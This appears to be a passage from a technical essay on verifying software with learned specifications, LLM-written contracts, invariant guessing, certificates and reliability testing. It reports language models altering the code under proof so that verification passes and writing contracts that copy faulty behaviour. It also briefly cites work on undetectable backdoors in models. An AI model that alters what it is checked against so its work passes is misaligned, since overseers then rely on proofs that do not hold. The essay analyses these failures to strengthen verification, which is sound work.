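In the experiments, a simulated teacher labelled runs according to 36 target formulas. For 20 of them, any sequence of events was possible; the other 16 were set in simulated environments such as a taxi service and an office floor. When the learner compared all rivals, it identified every target. After the ten initial labels, it needed an average of 6.2 more for the first group and 2.5 more for the second. The largest searches generated 5.1 million candidates, and the targets in those searches took 20.9 labels on average, including the first ten, which is about as many steps as it takes to narrow five million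 candidates to one by repeated halving.

Roy and Huang also tried a shortcut that compares the hypothesis with only three rivals per round. Depending on the order of the rivals, it found the right formula in 64 to 100 of 100 runs on free sequences and in 40 to 64 of 80 runs in the environments. On free sequences, the final check caught all 44 wrong formulas within 60 fresh runs. In the environments, it caught only 3 of 135 within 60 runs and 21 of the 135 within 300.

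The formulas that escaped detection disagreed with the target on at most an estimated 0.2 per cent of the test runs, so a small ε was correct for those runs. But the runs came from an agent that chose its actions at random and so seldom reached the places where the formulas differ from the target. A robot trained to deliver coffee would reach those places very often, and the inequality needs an ε that holds for that robot's runs.

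The exact result is also limited, because the exactness theorem applies only if the search includes the true rule. The researchers set the size limit one symbol above the size of the target, which a real user would not know. Their largest targets had seven symbols, whereas the server's true rule has 16 when written most directly in their notation. A search that stops before 16 symbols may not include that rule. One search with a limit of nine symbols generated 31.4 million formulas, and each extra symbol multiplies the number by roughly six to eight.

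Users can also give hints in words, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". Correct hints that narrowed the search saved up to 16 per cent of the labels. Incorrect ones cut the success rate to between 54 and 74 per cent, even when the learner compared all rival formulas, because it could settle on a wrong formula within the narrowed search. Incorrect hints did no harm when the learner used them only to decide which formulas to try first.

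A wrong label is worse than a wrong hint because it permanently eliminates the correct formula. The simulated teacher never made mistakes, and Roy and Huang leave human users and noisy labels to future work. Using a language model to label the examples would not solve this. In *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, an older model, whether various binary numbers were divisible by three, repeating the question 30 times for each number. For several numbers it was wrong more than half the time, so taking a majority vote over more answers would only make the wrong result more likely. Their algorithm tolerates such errors, but it relies on an equivalence check that is always right, and nobody can provide one when the requirement exists only in people's heads.

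### Contracts written by language models

A language model can also write the requirement directly, usually as a contract. The precondition states which inputs the program must handle, and the postcondition states what must be true of the output. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. If the postcondition requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

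A contract can accept bad runs because its postcondition is too weak, as in the sorting example, or because its precondition is too strict, so the program may do anything on some valid inputs. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) shows a verified contract with both defects. The Java method swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The contract requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so "a" could become "Q", and its precondition excludes valid inputs such as "+". The opposite mistakes, a lax precondition or an overly demanding postcondition, can make a correct program fail verification but cannot make a faulty one pass.

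Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, measured how often models write correct contracts from a plain description alone. They gave models 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and asked them to write contracts for Verus, a verifier for Rust. They compiled the contracts into runnable checks and tested them on an average of more than 200 cases per problem. Many of the cases were inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's solutions. The best model in May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a contract that passed every test for 77.8 per cent of the problems. The other leading models did so for 51 to 58 per cent.

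GPT-5.3-Codex wrote contracts that accepted every valid case for 76.6 per cent of the problems, but only 57.8 per cent also rejected every invalid one. Writing the contract was often harder than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues had test results for the model's code on 187 of the problems where its contract was wrong, and the model had solved 153 of them.

### Verified but too weak

When a model writes a contract for existing code, the verifier checks that the two agree, but a contract that passes can still be wrong. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 contracts that Verus had accepted. Tests exposed an error in 23.6 per cent of them. The researchers also had Verus try to prove each contract equivalent to the benchmark's reference contract, and they checked for contracts that exclude every input or allow every output. Only 42.3 per cent passed all three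 checks.

This figure is too pessimistic as a measure of safety, because it penalises contracts for demanding more than the reference. Verus proved 69.4 per cent of the contracts at least as strong as the reference. The rest include contracts with real gaps and contracts for which Verus failed to find a proof. One contract with a real gap is for a function that should return a shortest list from a collection. It fixes the length of the result but doesn't require the result to come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3], the answer [9] would satisfy it.

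Passing tests does not guarantee that a postcondition is strong enough either. When Wang, Jiang and colleagues weakened 415 postconditions, their tests detected 334 of the changes and missed 81. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) manually compares contracts that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for 110 programs with experts' solutions. It includes wrong postconditions that still verified, but simple tests exposed those errors.

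Mutants, which are copies of the program with small faults added, give another measure of a contract's strength. Most of them should fail verification under a strong contract. Of the case-swapping method's 33 mutants, 36 per cent failed under the defective contract and 94 per cent under an exact one. But 9 per cent failed even under an empty contract, because the verifier could not prove some unrelated range checks in the faulty code. Two mutants behaved exactly like the original, so no contract could reach 100 per cent.

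Misu and colleagues tested preconditions and postconditions separately, against valid and altered inputs and outputs. They examined 14,936 verified Java specifications, about 95 per cent of them written by language models that had seen the code but no description of its purpose. Nearly 23 per cent had no postcondition. Only 35.6 per cent both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

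An incomplete postcondition can still find bugs. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that postconditions that models wrote from descriptions caught one in eight bugs in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects.

### When the code is wrong

In practice, people verify programs because they don't know whether they are correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, recreated this situation with 500 correct and 903 faulty C programs that people had written for programming contests. Each model received the plain requirement and the code, without being told whether the code was right, and wrote a contract that a verifier then checked against the code. Their counts show how much a successful verification is worth:

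| Model | Correct programs verified (of 500) | Faulty programs verified (of 903) | Faulty share of all verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 47% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 53% |

The figures in the last column would be lower in a collection with fewer faulty programs, and the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Still, 185 of the 462 verified programs were wrong, even though every proof was valid for its contract.

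Wang, Chen and colleagues classified the contracts by running them on tests, a method that agreed only moderately with human judgement on a sample of 150. By this classification, 111 of the 185 false passes came from contracts that described the faulty code's behaviour instead of the required behaviour. The rest came from contracts too weak to detect the fault. GPT-5.5 had the fewest false passes, but 27 of its 33 came from contracts that described the faulty behaviour. Each model produced a faithful contract for only about a quarter of the faulty programs, although some of GPT-5.5's contracts were too complicated for the tests to classify.

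Contracts that copy the code's mistakes are a particular problem for the inequality, because they allow exactly the faults that the program has. A random error in a contract matters only if the program happens to have a fault that the error allows.

### Checking a contract against intent

People can review contracts, but many users cannot read them. A second language model can help, although it makes mistakes too. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own contracts, it approved 49 of the 191 that tests had shown to be wrong.

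Amster and colleagues suspect that a judge who has just read "sort a list" expects the contract to describe sorting. Their tool therefore has one model translate the contract into plain English without seeing the requirement, and another compare the translation with the requirement. On contracts for the Dafny language, the tool caught 94.5 per cent of the mismatches and wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of the faithful contracts. The benchmark's designers chose only mismatched examples that passed Dafny's verifier, 182 in all. They made these by deliberately altering textbook programs, so the tool may do worse on mistakes that models make by themselves.

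Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they may share a misreading. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of small neural networks from 30 new plain-language specifications, and certified 25 of the networks as exact on every input of a stated domain. For these tasks, "exact" means that the network always agrees with a reference solution written by another model session. If both sessions had misunderstood a specification in the same way, the certificate would still be valid.

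### Is a human specification any more certain?

One could object that a learned specification is no worse than one written by a person, since people also make mistakes, and the evidence partly supports this. Wang, Jiang and colleagues screened the 762 reference contracts in their benchmark for possible defects and picked 61 for review. Reviewers found likely defects in 36 of the 61, mostly missing guarantees. For example, the reference contract for a function that finds the smallest number in an array did not require the result to be in the array, while all 11 verified contracts that models wrote for this function did. After the researchers repaired the reference, 10 of the 11 were equivalent to it.

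These 36 cases show that a hand-written specification needs checking as much as a learned one. They do not give an error rate for human authors, because the researchers selected the 61 contracts for looking suspicious, and at least one of the defects seems to have been introduced during translation from another language. The inequality applies to any specification H, whoever wrote it, and for most hand-written ones nobody has measured the second term.

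More importantly, the errors in a learned specification may not be independent of the program's. A model that reads the code before writing the requirement can copy a bug from the code into it. A person who writes the requirement before seeing the code may also forget a case, but has no reason to forget the same case as the programmer.

However, fewer contracts for correct programs verify when the code is hidden from the model. When Wang, Chen and colleagues showed the models only the requirement and the function's signature, 139 of 1,500 such contracts verified, compared with 277 when the models also saw the code. They also had the model work out the contract from the requirement first and then showed it the code. For the faulty programs, this raised the number of faithful contracts only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709, but the model could still change the contract after seeing the code.

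One remedy would be to finalize the contract before the model is given the code. The model needs the code mainly to produce loop invariants and other parts of the proof, and a verifier can check those without any information about what the program was intended to do.

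## When can a learned guess be turned into a proof?

Finding an invariant is much harder than checking one, so researchers often split the work. A learner guesses an invariant or some other certificate that a separate checker can use to confirm a claim. A sound checker accepts the certificate only if it holds in every case. This method, called guess and check, works even with an unreliable learner, because a bad guess wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

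### A guess that fits every sample

Take a loop with two variables, x and y, which both start at 0. Each pass adds 1 to x and 2 to y, and the loop stops when x equals n, a whole number that is not negative. The claim is that y equals 2n when the loop stops. An invariant proves this if it passes three checks:

1. It is true when the loop starts.
2. If it is true before a pass, it is true after the pass.
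3. If it is true when the loop stops, the claim follows.

Suppose the training data contains only runs of up to 100 passes. In these runs y never exceeds 200, so the learner may propose "y ≤ 200". This guess fits every sample and passes the first check, but it fails the second, because when y is 200 the next pass makes it 202. More runs of up to 100 passes would not have revealed the mistake, because the guess has zero error under the distribution of such runs.

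The guess "y = 2x" passes all three checks. At the start, 0 = 2 · 0. If y = 2x before a pass, then y + 2 = 2(x + 1), so the equation still holds afterward. When the loop stops, x = n and therefore y = 2n. This argument covers every n, including values on which nobody has run the loop.

In practice, a constraint solver searches for values of the variables that make one of the three checks fail, and the guess passes if the solver proves that none exist. This is possible because the checker has the code, and the second check concerns only one pass at a time, however long the runs are.

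If the vendor publishes the file server's code, the same method quickly exposes its fault. The natural invariant is that the server is open only if someone has logged in and not logged out since. The faulty code must track how much of OORORR has arrived. The solver can pick the state in which five of the six inputs have arrived, without working out how to get there. One more read opens the server, so the second check fails. This failure alone doesn't prove that the server has a bug, because the solver hasn't shown that any run reaches that state.

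### Learning from failed checks

In *Verification as Learning Geometric Concepts* (2013), Sharma, Gupta and colleagues treated the search for an invariant as a PAC learning problem. They ran a program to collect good states, which it reaches, and worked out some bad states, from which it would violate the claim being checked. A learner then looked for a formula that separates the good states from the bad ones.

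In one example, a program copies i and j into x and y, then counts both copies down until x is 0. The claim to prove is that y is also 0 at the end if i and j were equal. The researchers sampled 18 good and 24 bad states. With one family of candidate formulas, their tool found the invariant i + y = x + j in 0.09 seconds.

Sharma and colleagues add that real applications rarely meet the assumptions of PAC learning. Even when they do, a PAC guarantee is not enough for a proof, because a single misclassified state can make the second check fail. They therefore passed each candidate to a theorem prover, which made the final result exact whether or not the sampling assumptions held.

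When the second check fails, it is hard to tell what the learner should change. For "y ≤ 200", the solver might return the state x = 3, y = 200, which one pass turns into x = 4, y = 202. Neither state occurs in any real run, but the solver doesn't check for that. If the learner recorded the second state as good, it could never arrive at "y = 2x".

The ICE framework, which learns from examples, counterexamples and implications, solves this by storing the two states as a pair. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LimICE*, set out the rules:

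| Failed check | What the solver returns | What the next guess must do |
|---|---|---|
| True at the start | A starting state | Accept it |
| True after each pass | A state and its successor | Reject the first or accept both |
| Claim follows at the end | A final state that violates the claim | Reject it |

The guess "y = 2x" satisfies the rule for the pair above because it rejects the first state.

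LimICE also lets the learner build an invariant one piece at a time. In the example loop, "y ≠ 1" is true in every run, since y is always even, but it fails the second check because a pass through the loop would turn y = −1 into y = 1. Once the solver has accepted "y = 2x", it can rule out y = −1, and "y ≠ 1" meets the check. Each new piece has to remain true after a pass only if the pass starts in a state that the earlier pieces allow. It also needs to exclude only one of the bad final states found so far.

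### Invariants from language models

In LimICE, a language model proposes short formulas such as "x ≤ n", a search program combines them, and a solver checks the results. If the search runs out of candidates, an older ICE learner that builds decision trees tries to supply the missing piece.

With DeepSeek V3.2 as the language model, LimICE solved 349 of 367 problems with linear arithmetic, in 15 seconds on average, and 47 of 50 with nonlinear arithmetic. The best competing tool using the same language model solved 311 linear and 38 nonlinear problems. Among tools without a language model, one solved the most linear problems, 263, and another solved the most nonlinear ones, 20. The gap was widest on 54 harder linear problems that Fan, Yu and colleagues had added. LimICE solved 37 of them, the best competing tool with a language model solved 22, and the best without one solved 12.

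A much smaller language model, with 7 billion parameters, still solved 326 of the linear problems, mainly because the decision-tree learner made up for the model's weaker guesses. The learner handles only linear conditions, and the number of nonlinear problems solved fell to 32.

A guess can also be true but too weak. If the example loop ran while x < n instead of until x = n, "y = 2x" would no longer be enough to prove the claim. This invariant allows x to be greater than n when the loop stops, so the proof also needs "x ≤ n".

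Language models often leave such bounds out of their invariants. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that makes m passes, each of which adds 1 to a variable a or subtracts 1 from it. The claim to prove is that a ends up between −m and m. GPT-4o's invariant correctly related a to the pass counter but omitted the counter's upper limit. When told only that the invariant was too weak, GPT-4o replaced the correct part with the claim itself, which fails the second check.

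Their tool, LORIS, gives more precise feedback. It prompts the model to write out a proof, translates the steps into logical implications and checks each one with a solver. In this case, the solver rejected the step from "the counter exceeds m" to "the counter equals m + 1". When given this feedback, the model added the missing limit. With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 C programs and 47 of 50 nonlinear ones. It handles only programs with a single loop.

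### Contracts for helper functions

A verifier that reanalyses a function at every call soon becomes too slow. It can instead check once that the function meets a contract, then use the contract in place of the code wherever the function is called. A language model can write these contracts.

A weak contract is less dangerous as a helper than as the program's requirement. If a helper contract is too weak, the verifier only fails to prove the main claim, which someone else has already specified.

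*Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) uses helper contracts to check that an update does not break existing code. In its example, an old function should trim a box's width and height by 2 but trims only the width, and the new version fixes this. One caller reads only the width. The language model proposes a contract that gives the new width and leaves the height unspecified. A verifier confirms that the old function meets this contract. It then shows that any width the contract allows matches the new function's width, so the update cannot affect this caller.

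On a benchmark of function pairs, the tool gave no false proofs for the pairs it decided. It also found nine pairs that the benchmark had wrongly labelled as equivalent. Contracts that covered only what the caller needed were usually as strong as the tool could make them. When the researchers tried to strengthen the contracts, 45 of the 53 they could compare were equivalent to the originals. The guarantee covers only inputs on which both versions stop, so an update that introduces an infinite loop could still pass.

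If a contract's precondition can never be true, every function satisfies the contract, and the check passes without examining any behaviour. Charalambous and colleagues' tool therefore reports such a result as inconclusive.

Results are poorer for programs that build linked structures in memory. VeriFast, a verifier for such programs, needs many hints about which part of the program owns which piece of memory. In one example, 16 lines of code that add an item to a list require 34 lines of hints. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write such hints for 303 C functions, and 31.4 per cent of the attempts passed. In a sample of failures, 94 per cent of the errors involved knowledge specific to this kind of verifier, such as its syntax and its rules about memory, rather than general logic.

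The models were supposed to preserve the program's behaviour, but did so in only 91 per cent of cases. If a model changes the code, a valid proof applies to the changed program and not to the original. A guess-and-check tool therefore also has to confirm that the model has not changed the program's behaviour.

### Neural certificates

The invariant "y = 2x" proves that y = 2n if the loop stops, but not that it stops. If n were −1, x would count up forever without reaching n, and y = 2x would stay true throughout. Proving that the loop stops requires a ranking function, a quantity that stays at or above zero while the loop runs and falls by at least 1 on every pass. Here n − x works, as long as a second invariant, "x ≤ n", keeps it from going below zero.

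*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how neural networks can serve as such certificates. The learner samples steps of the system and trains a network whose output falls on each of them. A solver given a full description of the system then searches for any state in which the output does not fall, and the learner can add that state to the training data. For the example loop, a one-unit network computing max(0, n − x) is enough. Without "x ≤ n", the solver would find a counterexample such as x = 5, n = 3, where the output is 0 and stays there.

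Engineers use similar certificates, including barrier functions, to show that a machine stays out of danger. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety certificate as a function h whose safe region is where h ≥ 0. The machine must be able to remain in that region.

A car approaching a wall shows how this works. Let d be its distance from the wall, v its speed and b its strongest braking. The distance alone is not a certificate, because a fast car one metre from the wall cannot stop. The distance that would be left after full braking is one:

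$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

Under full braking, d changes at the rate −v and v at the rate −b, so h changes at the rate

$$-v - \frac{v}{b}(-b) = 0.$$

A car that brakes fully whenever h reaches zero therefore never hits the wall at speed. We can check the condition one state at a time, so we don't have to examine every possible drive. We can write h by hand for a car and a wall. Wang, Cohen and colleagues recommend learned certificates mainly for systems with many state variables, where classical methods become too laborious.

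### Checking a certificate everywhere or on samples

To check a learned h over the whole domain, a solver needs a formula for how the system moves. Someone who has only a simulator can instead test whether h satisfies its condition along sampled trajectories. Suppose a network learned h from drives at up to 30 metres per second and underestimates the stopping distance at higher speeds. Sampled drives at ordinary speeds will not reveal this, but a complete check at speeds of up to 40 metres per second will, because h marks as safe some states from which the car will crash, which would be impossible if the condition held in every state.

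If 300 sampled drives show no problem, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of drives are bad, but could get the same bound without h by watching for crashes. Each drive also ends, so it gives no evidence about what happens later, whereas a certificate that holds everywhere covers unlimited time.

Testing single states instead of whole drives can give an even weaker result. About 3,000 clean states, drawn at random from all the states that drives pass through, limit the share of bad states to 0.1 per cent. But if each drive passes through 1,000 states, drives could still contain as many as one bad state on average, so the test puts no useful limit on the share of drives that contain a bad state.

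Checking sampled states can prove a condition if there is a proven limit on how fast the condition's value changes from one state to the next. A sufficiently fine grid then rules out violations between its points. The number of points needed rises steeply with the number of variables. One of the vehicles that Wang, Cohen and colleagues study has five state variables, so a grid with 100 values for each would have ten billion points.

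### Verdicts without certificates

For their study of language models that predict termination directly, Sultan and colleagues used 2,328 C programs from the 2025 software verification competition, about two thirds of which always stop. They scored the verdicts by the competition's rules:

| Verdict | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | 2 |
| Correct "does not terminate", with a valid witness | 1 |
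| Correct "does not terminate", without one | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

One wrong "terminates" verdict cancels the points from sixteen correct ones, so answering "terminates" is worthwhile only if it is right more than 94 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore also tried unanimous voting. They drew ten answers for each program, ignored any "unknown", and used the verdict only if the rest agreed, answering "unknown" otherwise. Competition scores also weight program categories, and the maximum was 4,079 points.

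| | One answer | Unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3 | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

Among the specialised tools, PROTON scored 3,685, UAutomizer 3,334 and AProVE 2,219. With unanimous voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were behind only PROTON. The comparison does not adjust for computation, since the models ran on different hardware and voting took ten answers per program.

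When a model answered "does not terminate", it also had to supply a witness, a graph of a path that the program can follow forever. UAutomizer accepted the witness for only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct non-termination verdicts and 40.7% of Claude's. Poor formatting was not the main reason. All of GPT-5's witnesses had the right format, so the rejected ones failed because of their content. Programs whose witnesses failed were on average more than twice as long as those whose witnesses passed. The competition accepts a witness if any of several validators accepts it, so an official entry might have done somewhat better.

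A "terminates" verdict needed no certificate, and before the weighting such verdicts accounted for about four fifths of the available points. The high scores therefore show that the models usually predicted correctly, not that they could prove their predictions. Some of PROTON's verdicts have a similar weakness. According to Sultan and colleagues, its method for detecting endless loops is sound, but for termination it falls back on checks they call "high-confidence".

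GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and newer models may well score higher. A more important advance is to make a model supply a certificate for termination too. In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to generate ranking functions, which a verifier checks. Their tool, RAINFALL, returns either "terminates", with a checked ranking function, or "unknown".

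One example is a loop that runs while x > 0, and each pass subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y. If y starts negative, x grows at first, so x alone is not a ranking function. The proof needs two phases. While y is not positive, −y falls on every pass, and once y is positive, x falls until the loop stops.

RAINFALL catches several kinds of wrong guess on this program. In one, the model replaced "x − y" with "x − 1" in the code, which makes the proof easy but changes the program, and a comparison with the original code reveals the change. In another, the model left out the requirement that x must fall in the second phase. In a third, it used x − 2 instead of x, and the verifier found that x − 2 is negative when x = 1, before the loop has finished. The tool reports each error to the model, which then tries again.

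With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 programs, 22 more than PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category in 2026. Between them, the two tools proved termination for 346. Every test program terminates, so the results don't show how the tools handle infinite loops. Like LORIS, RAINFALL handles only programs with a single loop.

### Models that prove each answer

Guess and check also works for answers that are not about programs. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies models that give an answer and then prove to a verifier that it is right. The verifier is a fast algorithm that people have written and analysed. It may send the model several rounds of questions that depend on random choices and on earlier replies. Computer scientists call this exchange an interactive proof.

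A verifier can check some answers with a simple test that doesn't require questioning the model. Suppose a model outputs a matrix C as the product of two large matrices, A and B. The verifier picks a random column vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying A and B again. If C is wrong, one comparison misses the error with probability at most one half, and twenty comparisons with independently chosen vectors all miss it with probability less than one in a million.

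Let F(x) be the correct answer to input x, and let D be a distribution of inputs. The verifier has soundness error s if

$$\text{for every } x,\ \text{every } y \neq F(x) \text{ and every model:}\quad \Pr[\text{verifier accepts } y] \le s.$$

A model is β-self-proving if

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\text{verifier accepts the model's own answer}] \ge \beta.$$

Soundness holds for every input, even against a model built to deceive the verifier, but success holds only on average over D. If β is 0.9, the model may fail on a tenth of the inputs drawn from D, and it may fail on every input of a kind that D rarely produces. When the model fails, the user usually sees a rejection instead of accepting a wrong answer. Amit and colleagues also show that such a model answers correctly with probability at least β − s on an input drawn from D.

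The probability s comes from the verifier's own random choices, which nobody else controls, so it applies to the particular question a user has asked. The error bound ε in a sampled guarantee depends instead on how likely that question was under the test distribution. The verifier can make s arbitrarily small by repeating its checks. In one group of tasks in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026), the chance of accepting a false claim is below 2^−23, about one in eight million. If a user keeps asking until the verifier accepts, a wrong answer has another chance of being accepted each time, so s must be small enough to allow for repeated attempts.

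People can act as verifiers too, but they make mistakes. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider an organiser who checks a schedule by picking requirements at random. If one of 50 requirements fails, the organiser needs 149 random checks to find it with 95 per cent probability. But if the organiser wrongly rejects one correct entry in a hundred, a perfect schedule passes all 149 checks only about 22 per cent of the time. In this example, checking all 50 requirements once would be quicker and more reliable. Zhang and colleagues derive conditions under which several small checks are reliable enough and a single large one is not, but they tested their protocol only with language models in both roles.

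### When the check fails

A passed check proves the claim, but the claim may still be true if the check fails. The guess may have been wrong or too weak, or the solver may have run out of time. No algorithm can decide every such question, so some of these failures are unavoidable.

In two of the experiments above, every failure was on a program that did have the property to be proved. Fan, Tran and colleagues had a verified version of each of their 303 functions, so none of the failed attempts meant that the code was wrong. All 25 programs that RAINFALL could not handle do terminate, so a user who took "unknown" to mean an endless loop would have been wrong about each of them.

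Showing that a program is faulty requires evidence of the fault, such as a real run that breaks the rule or a valid witness of an endless loop. After thirty failed guesses, the user knows only that those thirty did not work, because the guesses are not random draws from a set in which a correct program's invariant appears with some known probability. The zero-failure bound therefore has no counterpart here.

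## What does a sampled guarantee say about safety?

When nobody can find a certificate, tests may be the only evidence that a program is safe. A sampled guarantee bounds the failure rate under the test distribution D by ε, with confidence 1 − δ. Safety also depends on how often people use the program, how much harm a failure does, whether real inputs resemble the tests, and whether somebody is trying to cause a failure.

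### Exposure and severity

Suppose 300,000 tests without a failure have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate ε is at most 10^−5, or one failure in 100,000 uses. Over a billion uses, this guarantee allows 10,000 failures on average, although the true number may be zero.

If each use fails independently with probability ε, the probability of at least one failure in N uses is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 10^−5, this reaches 63 per cent after 100,000 uses. To claim that the program has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever failing during its N uses, a vendor would need ε to be about 0.05/N. By the zero-failure bound, showing this with 95 per cent confidence requires about 60N tests with no failures, which is sixty times the number of runs by all users combined.

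Because ε is an average over D, the failures may also be concentrated among a few people. If 100,000 customers use a server equally often, an error of 10^−5 could mean that it fails every time for one customer and never for the others.

The calculation also counts every failure equally, whether the program misspells a word or deletes a database. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 uses, but a failure costs $1 in the first and $10 million in the second, their expected losses per use are $0.00001 and $100. A bound ε on the probability of failure gives a bound on expected loss only if we also know the maximum cost of a failure, C. The expected loss per use is then at most εC.

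Counting only disasters as failures doesn't help much. After 300,000 tests without a disaster, the upper bound on the disaster rate is still 10^−5. If only one failure in a thousand is a disaster, the true disaster rate may be 10^−8, but confirming that takes 300 million tests without a disaster.

### When real inputs differ from the tests

Let Q be the distribution of inputs in actual use. If no input is more than M times as likely under Q as under D, then

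$$Q(\text{failure})=\sum_{x\text{ fails}}Q(x)\;\le\;M\sum_{x\text{ fails}}D(x)\;\le\;M\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the file server's tests picked each of the 729 sequences of six inputs with equal probability, so its error was 1/729. A badly written client then starts to send the fatal sequence, OORORR, in a tenth of its sessions. That sequence is now about 73 times as likely as it was in testing, and the server fails in 10 per cent of sessions, the maximum the formula allows. A tester who had shown only that ε was at most 1 per cent could now guarantee only that the failure rate is at most about 73 per cent.

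If the tests used sequences of five inputs and clients send sequences of six, a tested error of zero does not limit the error in use, because the longer sequences had probability zero in testing.

M can be enormous when inputs have many parts. If a form has 20 independent fields, and each has one value that is twice as likely in use as in testing, then the combination of those 20 values is 2^20, or about a million, times as likely in use as in testing. With ε = 10^−5, the bound Mε is about 10, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The real failure rate may hardly have changed, but the tests can't show that.

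A tester who knows M can restore the original bound by running M times as many tests. M is hard to find because it has to hold for every input that might fail, and nobody knows which inputs those are. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from measurements in another.

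### Attackers

An attacker chooses input sequences instead of drawing them from D. There are about 3.5 billion sequences of twenty inputs, so if D is uniform over them, ε = 10^−5 allows up to about 35,000 of them to open the server without a login. An attacker needs only one of these and can use it every time.

The guarantee limits only attackers who guess at random. If the true error is close to the bound, even they can easily find a failing input, because it takes 100,000 attempts on average, or less than two minutes at a thousand attempts a second. If the error is far lower, guessing may be hopeless, but an attacker who has read the code doesn't have to guess. For example, random tests have practically no chance of hitting the fault in the program that fails only when two 64-bit integers are both zero, but anyone who knows about the fault can trigger it at once.

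*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger negative result for machine-learning models. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can alter a model so that no efficient black-box test can detect the change.

### Failure rates near one in a billion

Some harms are so serious that even a very low rate matters. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini think this is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure in 30 years.

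By the zero-failure bound, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most one per billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The fleet in the example flies about 100 million hours in its 30 years, a thirtieth of the hours required.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, do a similar calculation for a system allowed to fail with probability 10^−9 in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours, so running one copy until it fails would take 1.14 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once until one fails would still take 114 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies because such systems are expensive.

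Butler and Finelli also consider whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs they have already fixed. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued and the system read ten inputs a second, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

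Another idea is to have separate teams each write a version of the program and to combine the outputs. If two versions each failed on one input in 100,000 and their failures were independent, both would fail on only one in ten billion. Butler and Finelli object that no experiment can confirm independence at such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini report that extra versions helped in experiments, but much less than independence would imply. One reason is that an input that is difficult for one team is often difficult for the others.

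Littlewood and Strigini prefer to ask what a tester should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derive

$$\Pr[\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}]=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After a system runs for any period without failure, it has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a billion more is about one in a million. For an even chance of a billion more, the tester must first observe a billion failure-free hours.

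The only shortcut is to start with a strong belief that the program is reliable, and that belief needs its own evidence. Suppose a company's development method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in all ten of its previous projects. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next project succeeds is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92 per cent, which is far too low to justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

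These arguments do not apply equally to all software. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system reads only one input a day, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough. Flight controls, however, read ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, even though it recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

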